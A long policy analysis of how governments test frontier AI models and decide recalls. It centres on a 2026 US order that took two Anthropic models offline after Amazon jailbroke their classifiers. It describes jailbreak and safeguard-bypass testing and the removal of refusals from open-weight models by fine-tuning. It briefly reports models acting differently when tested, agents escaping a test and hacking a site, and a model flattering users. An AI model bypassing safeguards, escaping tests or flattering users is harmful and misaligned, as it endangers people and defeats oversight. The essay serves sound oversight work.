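# Governments' limited means of testing AI models and the effect on recall decisions

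## What recalling an AI model means and what it requires

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. People use them to write, program and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same skills can help someone break into a computer network or work towards a biological weapon, and governments have begun to claim the power to take models away from users. In June 2026 a US government order took two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline, and European Union law now also provides for recalling a model. Governments need evidence about a model to use this power well, and the company that built the model usually holds most of that evidence.

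### Recall, withdrawal and restriction

A recall is an order or decision that ends the use of a model already supplied to users. A withdrawal stops further supply of the model. A restriction is milder than either and limits who may use the model, where, or with which functions.

The terms "recall" and "withdrawal" come from product safety law, where they apply to objects. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which governs checks on goods sold in the EU, a recall aims at "the return of a product" that the end user already has, and a withdrawal keeps a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. Users cannot return a chatbot as they would a faulty kettle, so *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, widens the definition of recall to include "taking out of service or disabling the use of an AI system" as well as return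 to the provider. The Act keeps the definition of withdrawal almost word for word.

The wording fits frontier models imperfectly. Both definitions concern an "AI system", meaning the product built around a model, such as a chat application. Yet *Article 93*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, lets the Commission request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Act does not define recalling a model, and the sensible course is to apply the definition for systems. That definition covers systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so on a literal reading cutting off a household user is not a recall. The Act does not define restriction either. Its meaning depends on "making available on the market", which is the commercial supply of a system or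 a general-purpose model, paid or free.

In practice, a restriction can become a recall. The June order barred foreign nationals from the two models, but Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable them for every customer to comply. Anthropic accurately spoke of "recalling a commercial model".

### Hosted and open-weight models

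Whether a recall can work depends on where the model runs. Most frontier models are hosted, meaning that the trained parameters, or weights, stay on servers the developer controls and users send requests over the internet. The developer can therefore stop all use by shutting off those servers. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21pm Eastern time on a Friday. By 12:25am, Kahn (2026) was reporting in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company had cut off access.

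A developer that hosts its model can also take smaller steps, such as adding a filter, closing an account, turning off a function or restoring an earlier version. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares that episode with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Users were downloading it more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI could take down its own page, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they have.

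Repairing an open-weight model is nearly as hard as recalling it. A host can roll out a fix to everyone at once, but a fix to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers choose to install it, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. A determined user can also remove safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help. Anyone who runs the model can delete a filter that ships alongside it, and further training (fine-tuning) on a modest set of examples can remove the refusals built into the weights. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned for this purpose. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls the developer's position before release the "irreversibility dilemma".

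A recall will still cut off most ordinary users if sharing sites remove the files and cloud companies stop running the model for customers. But the people who wanted the model for an attack are the most likely to have kept a copy.

Open weights also limit what the recall of a hosted model can achieve. The 2024 *Recommendations* of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency, include tracking the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Restrictions on open weights work best during that interval, because afterwards it may be impossible to remove the capability from circulation. The runway has become shorter, at least for computer hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well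 on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Recalling a hosted model because of its capabilities, rather than a fault specific to it, would therefore probably delay wider access to those capabilities by only a few months.

Governments cannot recall open-weight models, but they can test them more freely than models that run only on the developer's servers. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, look inside it, alter it and repeat an experiment as often as they like without asking the developer. The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model made independent safety research possible on a system close to the frontier. Governments usually examine server-based models, which they could have switched off within hours, on terms the developer has agreed to.

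### What a tester can examine

Tests of a model cover three things. Capability is what the model can do when someone tries to get the best out of it. Tendency, usually called "propensity" in the technical literature, is what the model is inclined to do. Safeguard tests show whether the model's protections hold against a user trying to get past them, typically with a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that defeats them. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a ten-member international network of government testing bodies, treats these as separate kinds of evaluation with separate methods.

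Safeguard tests and capability tests treat refusals differently. If a model declines to answer a question about growing a pathogen, that counts as a success in a safeguard test, but in a capability test the model scores as though it did not know the answer. Capability testers therefore adjust their prompts and settings to draw out what the model knows, which is called elicitation. Without it, they risk badly underestimating the model. GPT-4o's flattery, by contrast, was a tendency. It took no attacker or unusual skill, and occurred with ordinary users. Tests of tendency are also the most exposed to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because a model may behave better when it notices.

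One type of finding rarely settles whether a model is dangerous. A jailbreak matters little if the model contains no harmful knowledge. A dangerous capability may be tolerable in a hosted model with strong safeguards but not in an open-weight model, where users can remove them. Casper and colleagues therefore want testers to tamper with open-weight models as a hostile user would, and then evaluate them.

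### The findings behind a reasoned recall

European product law gives a rough template for the evidence a recall requires. Under the European Union's 2019 regulation, authorities must base a finding of serious risk on an assessment of the hazard and its likelihood. They can order a recall only when no other effective means would remove the risk, and any order must state its exact grounds. A recital to the AI Act, which the legal-text site Springlex (2024) reproduces, extends the right to be told those grounds to providers of general-purpose models. Applied to an AI model, and with one addition from the American debate, these rules would require four findings.

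The failure has to be reproducible, though it need not happen every time. A model can answer the same question differently when asked again, and a developer can change a hosted model overnight, so a single alarming transcript may be a fluke or may come from a version no longer in service. NAAIMES advises testers to record the model version, provider, prompts and settings, and to report the uncertainty in their results. A jailbreak that works once in two hundred attempts is still useful to someone who can automate the attempts, but the authority should know whether the failure is rare or consistent.

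The next consideration is severity. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the severity of a safeguard failure depends largely on its breadth. A universal jailbreak gets a model to provide many kinds of prohibited help, while a narrow one gets a few answers in particular circumstances. Anthropic's objection to the June order rested partly on this distinction.

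The United States adds the concept of marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of the tools and models people already have. NTIA made it the test for restricting open weights and concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. Anthropic argued similarly in June 2026 that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. To check such a claim, a government must also test the rival models, which multiplies the work. A real objection to the standard is that if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, no single release ever seems dangerous enough to stop, and a fault found in every company's models is no reason to restrict any of them. Under the EU product regulation, risk depends on the hazard and its likelihood, without any comparison to other models. An authority that recalls one model should either show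 that it is worse than those still on sale or be ready to explain why the others may stay.

Last, a recall requires some reason to think that a lesser measure would not be enough. This is hard to show for a hosted model, because there are many lesser measures and the engineers who know whether a new filter will work are employed by the developer. It is easy to show for an open-weight model already in circulation, but of little use because the recall will not work either, so this judgment should be made before release.

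An authority may not have time for all this in an emergency. In urgent cases, the EU regulation lets it act before hearing the company, provided that it hears the company as soon as possible afterwards and reviews the order promptly. The four findings then help determine whether the model can be made available again.

### Independence and the public bodies

If a government took all of these findings from the developer, it would be relying on the judgement of the party with the most to lose from a recall. A test is independent if its design, running and interpretation do not depend on the developer's judgement, even if the developer supplies the access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) also requires that the tester be free of undue influence from whoever provides the computers and be able to repeat the work over time. For a recall, it helps to break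 independence into four parts.

Evaluators first need access to the model. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations that Adan and colleagues draw on, sets open-ended querying as the minimum and access to the model's internal workings as the ideal. The terms of access matter as much as its depth. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a set procedure for evaluators to get more access during a review, so that they can follow up on unexpected findings.

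The second part is expertise, which money cannot always supply quickly. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the state of the research. They found that governments were writing rules that depended on tests nobody yet knew how to run reliably.

"Resources" means computing power, money and time, and also covers who can take them away. A laboratory that runs on a developer's free credits can lose them whenever the developer decides to stop providing them.

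The fourth part is freedom to report, which means the tester can publish its findings, or at least pass them to whoever decides, without the developer's approval. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns against letting a developer control an assessor's notes and records. It also suggests cooling-off periods before assessors take jobs in the industry, since someone hoping to be hired may soften a finding.

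In practice, an institute can have some of these parts and lack others. Adan and colleagues traced who did what in three joint testing exercises that government institutes ran in 2024 and 2025. In the last one, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran a model; the EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed the tests but did not control the infrastructure never got beyond partial independence. They concede that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run tests as part of independence. Open weights solve the access problem and most of the reporting problem, since the tester signs no contract with the developer, but the tester still needs experts and computers.

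In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the Cabinet Office, tests leading models before and after release. It is not a regulator and does not approve or ban models, as the newspaper Eastern Eye explained in August 2026.

Its American counterpart is CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which changed its name in 2026. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, CAISI's role is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026.

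The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and may have independent experts evaluate a model. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, advises EU institutions and member states on digital security but cannot itself order a model off the market.

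## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Anyone could buy access to Fable 5, which had the strongest protections Anthropic had yet built. Mythos 5 went to members of Project Glasswing with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. In that programme, selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in important software. On 12 June the US Commerce Department issued the order that took both offline. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

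Without safeguards, the model is very good at hacking. Anthropic described one test in the system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. Mythos 5 had to turn known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed, into working attacks. It succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model.

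Fable 5's main protection against misuse of these abilities is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange. When a classifier flags a request that looks like hacking, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the classifiers would also flag some harmless requests.

### Tests before the release

Britain's AISI tested both the abilities and the protections of Mythos 5. It first ran early versions of the model against simulated company networks. The model took over one network from start to finish in six of ten attempts, matching Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had given to Glasswing members in April. AISI concluded that Mythos 5 could attack small, poorly defended networks once it was inside them, but cautioned that its simulations had no active defenders.

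Anthropic then gave AISI the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, AISI's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, including how to find and exploit vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to longer tasks in which the model uses software tools. The model sometimes carried out several malicious steps, but the testers could not reliably get it to complete an attack. AISI called these interim results from a compressed testing window, and it was still testing when Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic published the findings in the system card, which any official could read from 9 June.

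Anthropic's own results were more favorable. Its automated attacker, which could start again whenever a classifier blocked it, completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. A public contest with prizes for jailbreaks drew about 100,000 attempts, which produced two narrow successes and no universal jailbreak. However, contestants were attacking Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and they could not automate their attacks through a direct connection to the model. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew only 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.

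Most of the outside firms Anthropic engaged also worked on the Opus 4.8 stand-in. One of them, Trajectory Labs, took five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak to exploit a Firefox flaw. Another partner, which Anthropic did not name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers. AISI's quicker success suggests that the safeguards worked well against familiar jailbreaks but less well against experts who wrote new ones.

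Much less is public about American testing. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic listed the US government among those who had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch. CEPA, a Washington think tank, also describes a pre-release review by the US and Britain. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the system card includes several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AISI and none from its American counterpart, CAISI.

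### Amazon's report

The evidence that set off the order came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. Amazon's researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past the safeguards, so that the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Accounts differ on whether the government had asked Amazon for this. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing two sources familiar with Amazon, reports that the company promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the matter on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent Jassy to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heard about the jailbreak that day, along with a warning about the hacking abilities of every leading model.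 But *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering an administration request for feedback. Amazon would not discuss the conversations. Officials were using a private company as a tester if they did ask, and otherwise learned of the fault largely by luck.

At least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* makes a stronger claim, that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. Neither outlet named the five or described a test by any of them, and Anthropic said it understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. The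 stronger claim therefore has little support so far.

A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". In July a US official told Axios, for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), that the government had run its own tests once it became clear that the issue needed attention. Neither official explained whether the testers had reproduced the bypass, tried to extend it or only read about it.

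### The order of 12 June

On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met other officials to discuss the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company received a call at 1pm giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued in a series of calls that the bypass was narrow and that other models could do the same things.

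Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived shortly after five. It was an is-informed letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic would need approval before supplying either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own staff. The requirement applied inside the United States because US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by about 10pm.

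The letter restricted who could use the models, but Lutnick meant it to work as a recall. According to Axios, Amodei called back that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the administration's AI czar, gave the government's version on Saturday, in an account reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the administration acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Sacks was relaying conversations with people inside and outside government, and presented the account as what he believed to be true. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the fault or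 pause access.

A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call, only a demand to remove the model within 90 minutes. The two sides agree that Anthropic kept the models up past the deadline and that Amodei thought the bypass was minor, but they disagree about whether the company refused to fix it. Anthropic could hardly have trained and checked a new classifier in 90 minutes, so the practical choice that Friday was whether to switch the models off while it worked on one.

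Anthropic objected to both the process and the conclusion. By Friday evening the government had given it only verbal evidence, and the letter contained no specifics about the danger. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so under a statutory process based on technical facts.

Amazon's findings also don't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Its users already had the hacking abilities that a jailbreak of Fable 5 might have unlocked, and Anthropic had given them access for that reason. Officials may have treated the two products as one model. But the Washington Post, as Herrera and Nolan relate, reported that officials had an older grievance. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the list of Mythos users the administration had approved, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties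 to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said the firm had quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

The news outlet Semafor cited one person who said the order was partly a response to suspected access to Mythos by a China-linked group. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Sacks denied that the order was linked to Anthropic's earlier disputes with the administration, including one over military use of its models. The reasons for the order remain unsettled. If the Post is right, some officials wanted controls before anyone had found the bypass, and a careful test of the bypass might not have changed their minds.

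### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gives the most detailed public account of Amazon's findings. Anthropic gave the same problems to less capable models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

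Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but the comparison models were publicly available, so any agency with Amazon's report could have repeated the test without Anthropic's permission. People outside Anthropic also thought the findings modest. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Dozens of security practitioners said the reported jailbreaks showed no unique hacking ability, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

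An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The official was comparing what the models could produce if their safeguards failed, whereas Anthropic was comparing what they had produced. On the official's reasoning, a gap in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than the same gap in GPT-5.5's because Fable 5 can do more without them. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* makes a similar case for intervention. Anthropic itself had judged the model without safeguards too dangerous for general release, so if users can easily get past those safeguards, Fable 5 could pose a foreseeable national security risk.

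This is a fair argument, but it depends on whether someone could have developed Amazon's bypass into something more dangerous. AISI's work gives some grounds for concern, since its testers went from getting single answers to getting strings of malicious actions in about two days. But they used their own jailbreak, and no published test shows anyone doing the same with Amazon's. Anthropic maintains that Amazon's technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos and only got through requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution.

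An agency with the report, access to Fable 5 and a few days could have tried to extend the technique. That was probably the most useful test to run before deciding on a recall, but it is unknown whether the NSA or CAISI ran it. The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of what Amazon found, but it doesn't show whether the administration was right to fear what might follow.

### Repair and return

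Senior Anthropic engineers had reached Washington by Sunday 14 June. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Chris Fall, who heads CAISI, was holding technical meetings there that week. The first round of talks ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts regard as impossible with current methods.

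On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, while Fable 5 stayed offline pending a repair. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the government was more worried about who was using the model than about what it could do.

That repair was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give too little information to help an attacker. (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives 99.9%, which is higher than Anthropic's claim.) The figure covers only this technique, so it does not estimate how often a new jailbreak would succeed, and Anthropic's announcement did not include the number of trials behind it. The new classifier also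 interrupts harmless coding and debugging work more often than before.

CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change, and its researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. This is awkward for the government, because Fable 5 had the old set when Lutnick ordered it offline. It does not quite contradict the order, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw. But the public has the verdict from Anthropic, the company CAISI was checking, without the method or the numbers. Days after President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June, administration officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, as the Center for AI Safety noted.

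The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. To win approval, Anthropic agreed to more than the classifier. Lutnick's letter records a promise by Anthropic to look for and address security risks, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic also agreed to give government testers earlier access to models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with them and provide computing power for their research. It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

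Earlier access would let the government find a fault before the public does. The staff and computing power would also help, but the government's testers would then rely on a company for the means to check its products.

### Missing capacity and unused capacity

If the evidence for the order was poor, the government may have lacked the people, access or tools to test the bypass properly, or it may have had them and decided without waiting for the results.

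Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, denied any such weakness. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of another part of the department and pointed to CAISI. He declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that a letter of this kind did not require one.

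Kessler's answers are consistent with several versions of events. An evaluation of "dissemination" could be a technical test of Fable 5 or a judgement that a model with Mythos's abilities should not be on general sale at all. Kessler named CAISI as the body that makes assessments, which does not mean that CAISI had assessed Amazon's bypass by 12 June. S&P Global's account of the hearing includes no result, date or method.

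According to Transformer, CAISI "seems to have tested" the model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its technical capabilities, but the evaluations seem to have had little influence. Transformer instead attributes the decision to a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. The article does not date the test. A test before 9 June was probably too early to cover Amazon's technique, and a later one had to be done in at most three days.

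There is fairly good evidence that some testing capacity went unused. AISI's findings were in a public document three days before the order, and they described a jailbreak that appeared to go further than Amazon's, but no account of the Friday meetings mentions them. Testing the same prompts on rival models required no secret access or rare expertise, and Anthropic said on the evening of the order that GPT-5.5 could do the same things. CAISI later examined two sets of safeguards within two and a half weeks, which suggests that it could have given at least a preliminary opinion on one of them sooner. The June executive order may have made an early opinion less likely, because it divided responsibility for testing among several security agencies and gave CAISI no central role.

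Other facts suggest that the government did lack testing capacity. It appears to have learned of the bypass from Amazon rather than from its own testers, and AISI, which had found a comparable weakness, had run out of time before launch. Only Anthropic could make the repair, which required retraining its classifiers. An excellent public laboratory could not have done that, but it could have told officials how urgent the repair was.

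Until the government publishes what CAISI tested and when, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI missed the bypass, never looked for one like it, or found something similar and thought it minor. Either of the first two would be a reason to give CAISI more staff and earlier access. In the third case, CAISI already had the expertise, and the officials who met on the morning of 12 June needed only to consult it.

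## Five views on who should test and who should decide

Giving CAISI more staff to test models and requiring officials to consult it would each do little good without the other. Politicians, academics and think tanks in London, Brussels and Washington have proposed five solutions, and some support more than one.

### Public testers with a right of access

No British law obliges a developer to show AISI a model. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, says it wants Parliament to change that. The committee says voluntary cooperation has made AISI's work possible. But cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release or hear about a company's failures, and it does not settle what happens "when public and company safety assessments differ". When Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale before AISI had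 finished testing it, AISI had no power to make the company wait another week.

The committee's main premise is more about democracy than technology. It wants a government that answers to Parliament to decide which risks society should accept. A government can hardly do that if it sees only what a company chooses to show it.

The MPs identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and five concern evidence. The country has no statutory power to access models, no independent verification of developers' safety claims, no requirement for safety evidence before release, no mandatory reporting of incidents and too little protection for whistleblowers. The government also lacks the power to restrict or halt a deployment. The committee wants tighter control over what companies do with models before release, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. The other two gaps are the lack of a definition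 of acceptable risk and weak rules on liability and redress.

The committee thinks no single law would close all ten gaps. It suggests combining targeted legislation with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had already written to the AI minister in September, after OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026).

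*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that EU law already covers most of what is needed but that the Union lacks the machinery to enforce it. The paper calls for an AI Office that can test a model's hacking abilities in-house instead of accepting the developer's word. Its main example is ENISA, which spent weeks asking Anthropic for a place in Project Glasswing so that it could examine Mythos. The EU has the legal right to test models, which Britain lacks, but in CEPS's judgement it doesn't have the testers that Britain has. People who hold this view think a government needs both the legal right and the testers.

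Their difficulty is jurisdiction. The committee acknowledges that companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's legal reach, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could bar a company that refuses access from selling in Britain, but it could not send inspectors to the company's offices abroad. CEPS faces the same problem with open-weight models. A foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU, but this is of little use once copies of the model are circulating, so CEPS would also put obligations on the sites that distribute them.

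### Voluntary cooperation

Jonathan Reynolds, the UK business secretary, opposes making independent testing before release a legal duty and thinks no country could pass such a law alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that the problem with a legal step would be if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He does not deny the danger, but said it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

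His argument rests on Britain's weak bargaining position. British organisations mostly rent advanced AI from foreign companies through subscriptions and cloud services. A developer that faces a costly British test can comply, release its model late in Britain or skip the country. If it skips Britain, foreign hackers can still use the model against British targets, but British defenders cannot use it to protect them. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Reynolds warned that legislation could deprive Britain of the technology it needs to deal with the risks.

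Officials also worry that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. Companies are presumably more willing to share unreleased models with researchers who can't punish them for what they find. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release.

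Reynolds's objection is to Britain acting on its own, and the British government does not oppose testing itself. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for AI, one of which was that independent experts should check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside the companies. The committee's chair published a transcript of the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham wants to build international agreement on these principles during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Ministers have not ruled out a law for good, either. In a September letter to the committee, the AI minister wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

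The American case for voluntary testing starts from a stronger position because Washington has legal authority over most of the leading developers and could compel them to take part. But it worries about slowing them down while they compete with China. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites companies to submit models for testing before full release. It states that it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement", as quoted in the Miami Herald's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence*. The government has 30 days for its review, and PBS's *Trump signs executive order* suggests that companies might have found a longer period too burdensome. Companies have some reason to take part in a review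 they expect to be quick and fairly friendly, but they would have reason to use lawyers to resist a licensing board.

Yet a third party can interfere with AISI's access even when AISI and a developer are on good terms. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Politico reported in September 2026 that the White House had asked the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days. Byrne had already told ministers at a Business and Trade Committee hearing in July that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026).

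This episode weakens the case for relying on goodwill, but it does little to strengthen the case for a British law, because a company caught between a legal duty in London and a request from the White House would probably follow the White House. Narayan replied to Byrne in July that Britain should build leverage by securing enough chips, buying them from more suppliers and becoming strong in selected parts of the industry. That plan is sensible, but it will take years, and AISI needs to see models now.

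Reynolds also treats two possible losses as one, though each needs its own evidence. Britain might lose the right to buy a model, or AISI might lose the chance to test it early. Byrne replies to the first that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A company would leave only if it valued the British market at less than the cost of a test, and Reynolds's warning would be more persuasive with an example of a company that had left. The European experience is mildly reassuring, since Anthropic eventually admitted ENISA to Glasswing even though the EU has the stricter law. The fear about AISI's early access seems better founded, because companies grant that access as a favour and can withdraw it without losing any customers.

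### Licensed private evaluators

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, questions whether governments should run the tests. Hadfield helped develop the idea of the independent verification organisation, a private evaluator that the state licenses and supervises. Hadfield thinks the June order left the US government and a leading developer in a public dispute over whether a product was too dangerous to sell, with no neutral way to settle it.

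Hadfield prefers a paid market for testing to giving CAISI more money because "the tests don't exist yet," according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). Researchers can learn a great deal by attacking a model, but they cannot tell when they have tested enough to call it safe. Somebody has to invent the methods and reinvent them as models improve. Hadfield expects a market to do this faster than a government department, because it would draw investors and scientists into a field that now consists of a few small groups that depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

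A bipartisan bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would put a version of this into law. CAISI would decide how much risk is acceptable, with help from the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts. Private evaluators would test the most powerful models against that standard, monitor them continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If an evaluator found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. In June, by contrast, the administration itself judged the danger, chose the remedy and imposed it within a day.

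Good evidence supports the claim that the talent is outside government. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Hatheway proposes a network of research institutes in universities and non-profits, with stable funding, which would publish their methods and results. For Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose something closer to Hadfield's market. AISI would help set the requirements for testing firms, particularly those working on critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, the national body that certifies testing laboratories, would certify the firms that met them. AISI's free evaluation software, Inspect, would lower the cost of starting such a firm.

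A licence does not by itself make an evaluator independent. Hatheway notes that METR, a non-profit that tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, receives computing credits from companies it works with. A commercial evaluator that developers choose and pay would have even more reason to please them. Developers may also control what an evaluator can tell the public. Byrne told the prime minister in November that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Companies do have legitimate secrets, but somebody other than the developer has to decide which secrets are legitimate. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends secure, standardised levels of access so that security concerns do not block important tests.

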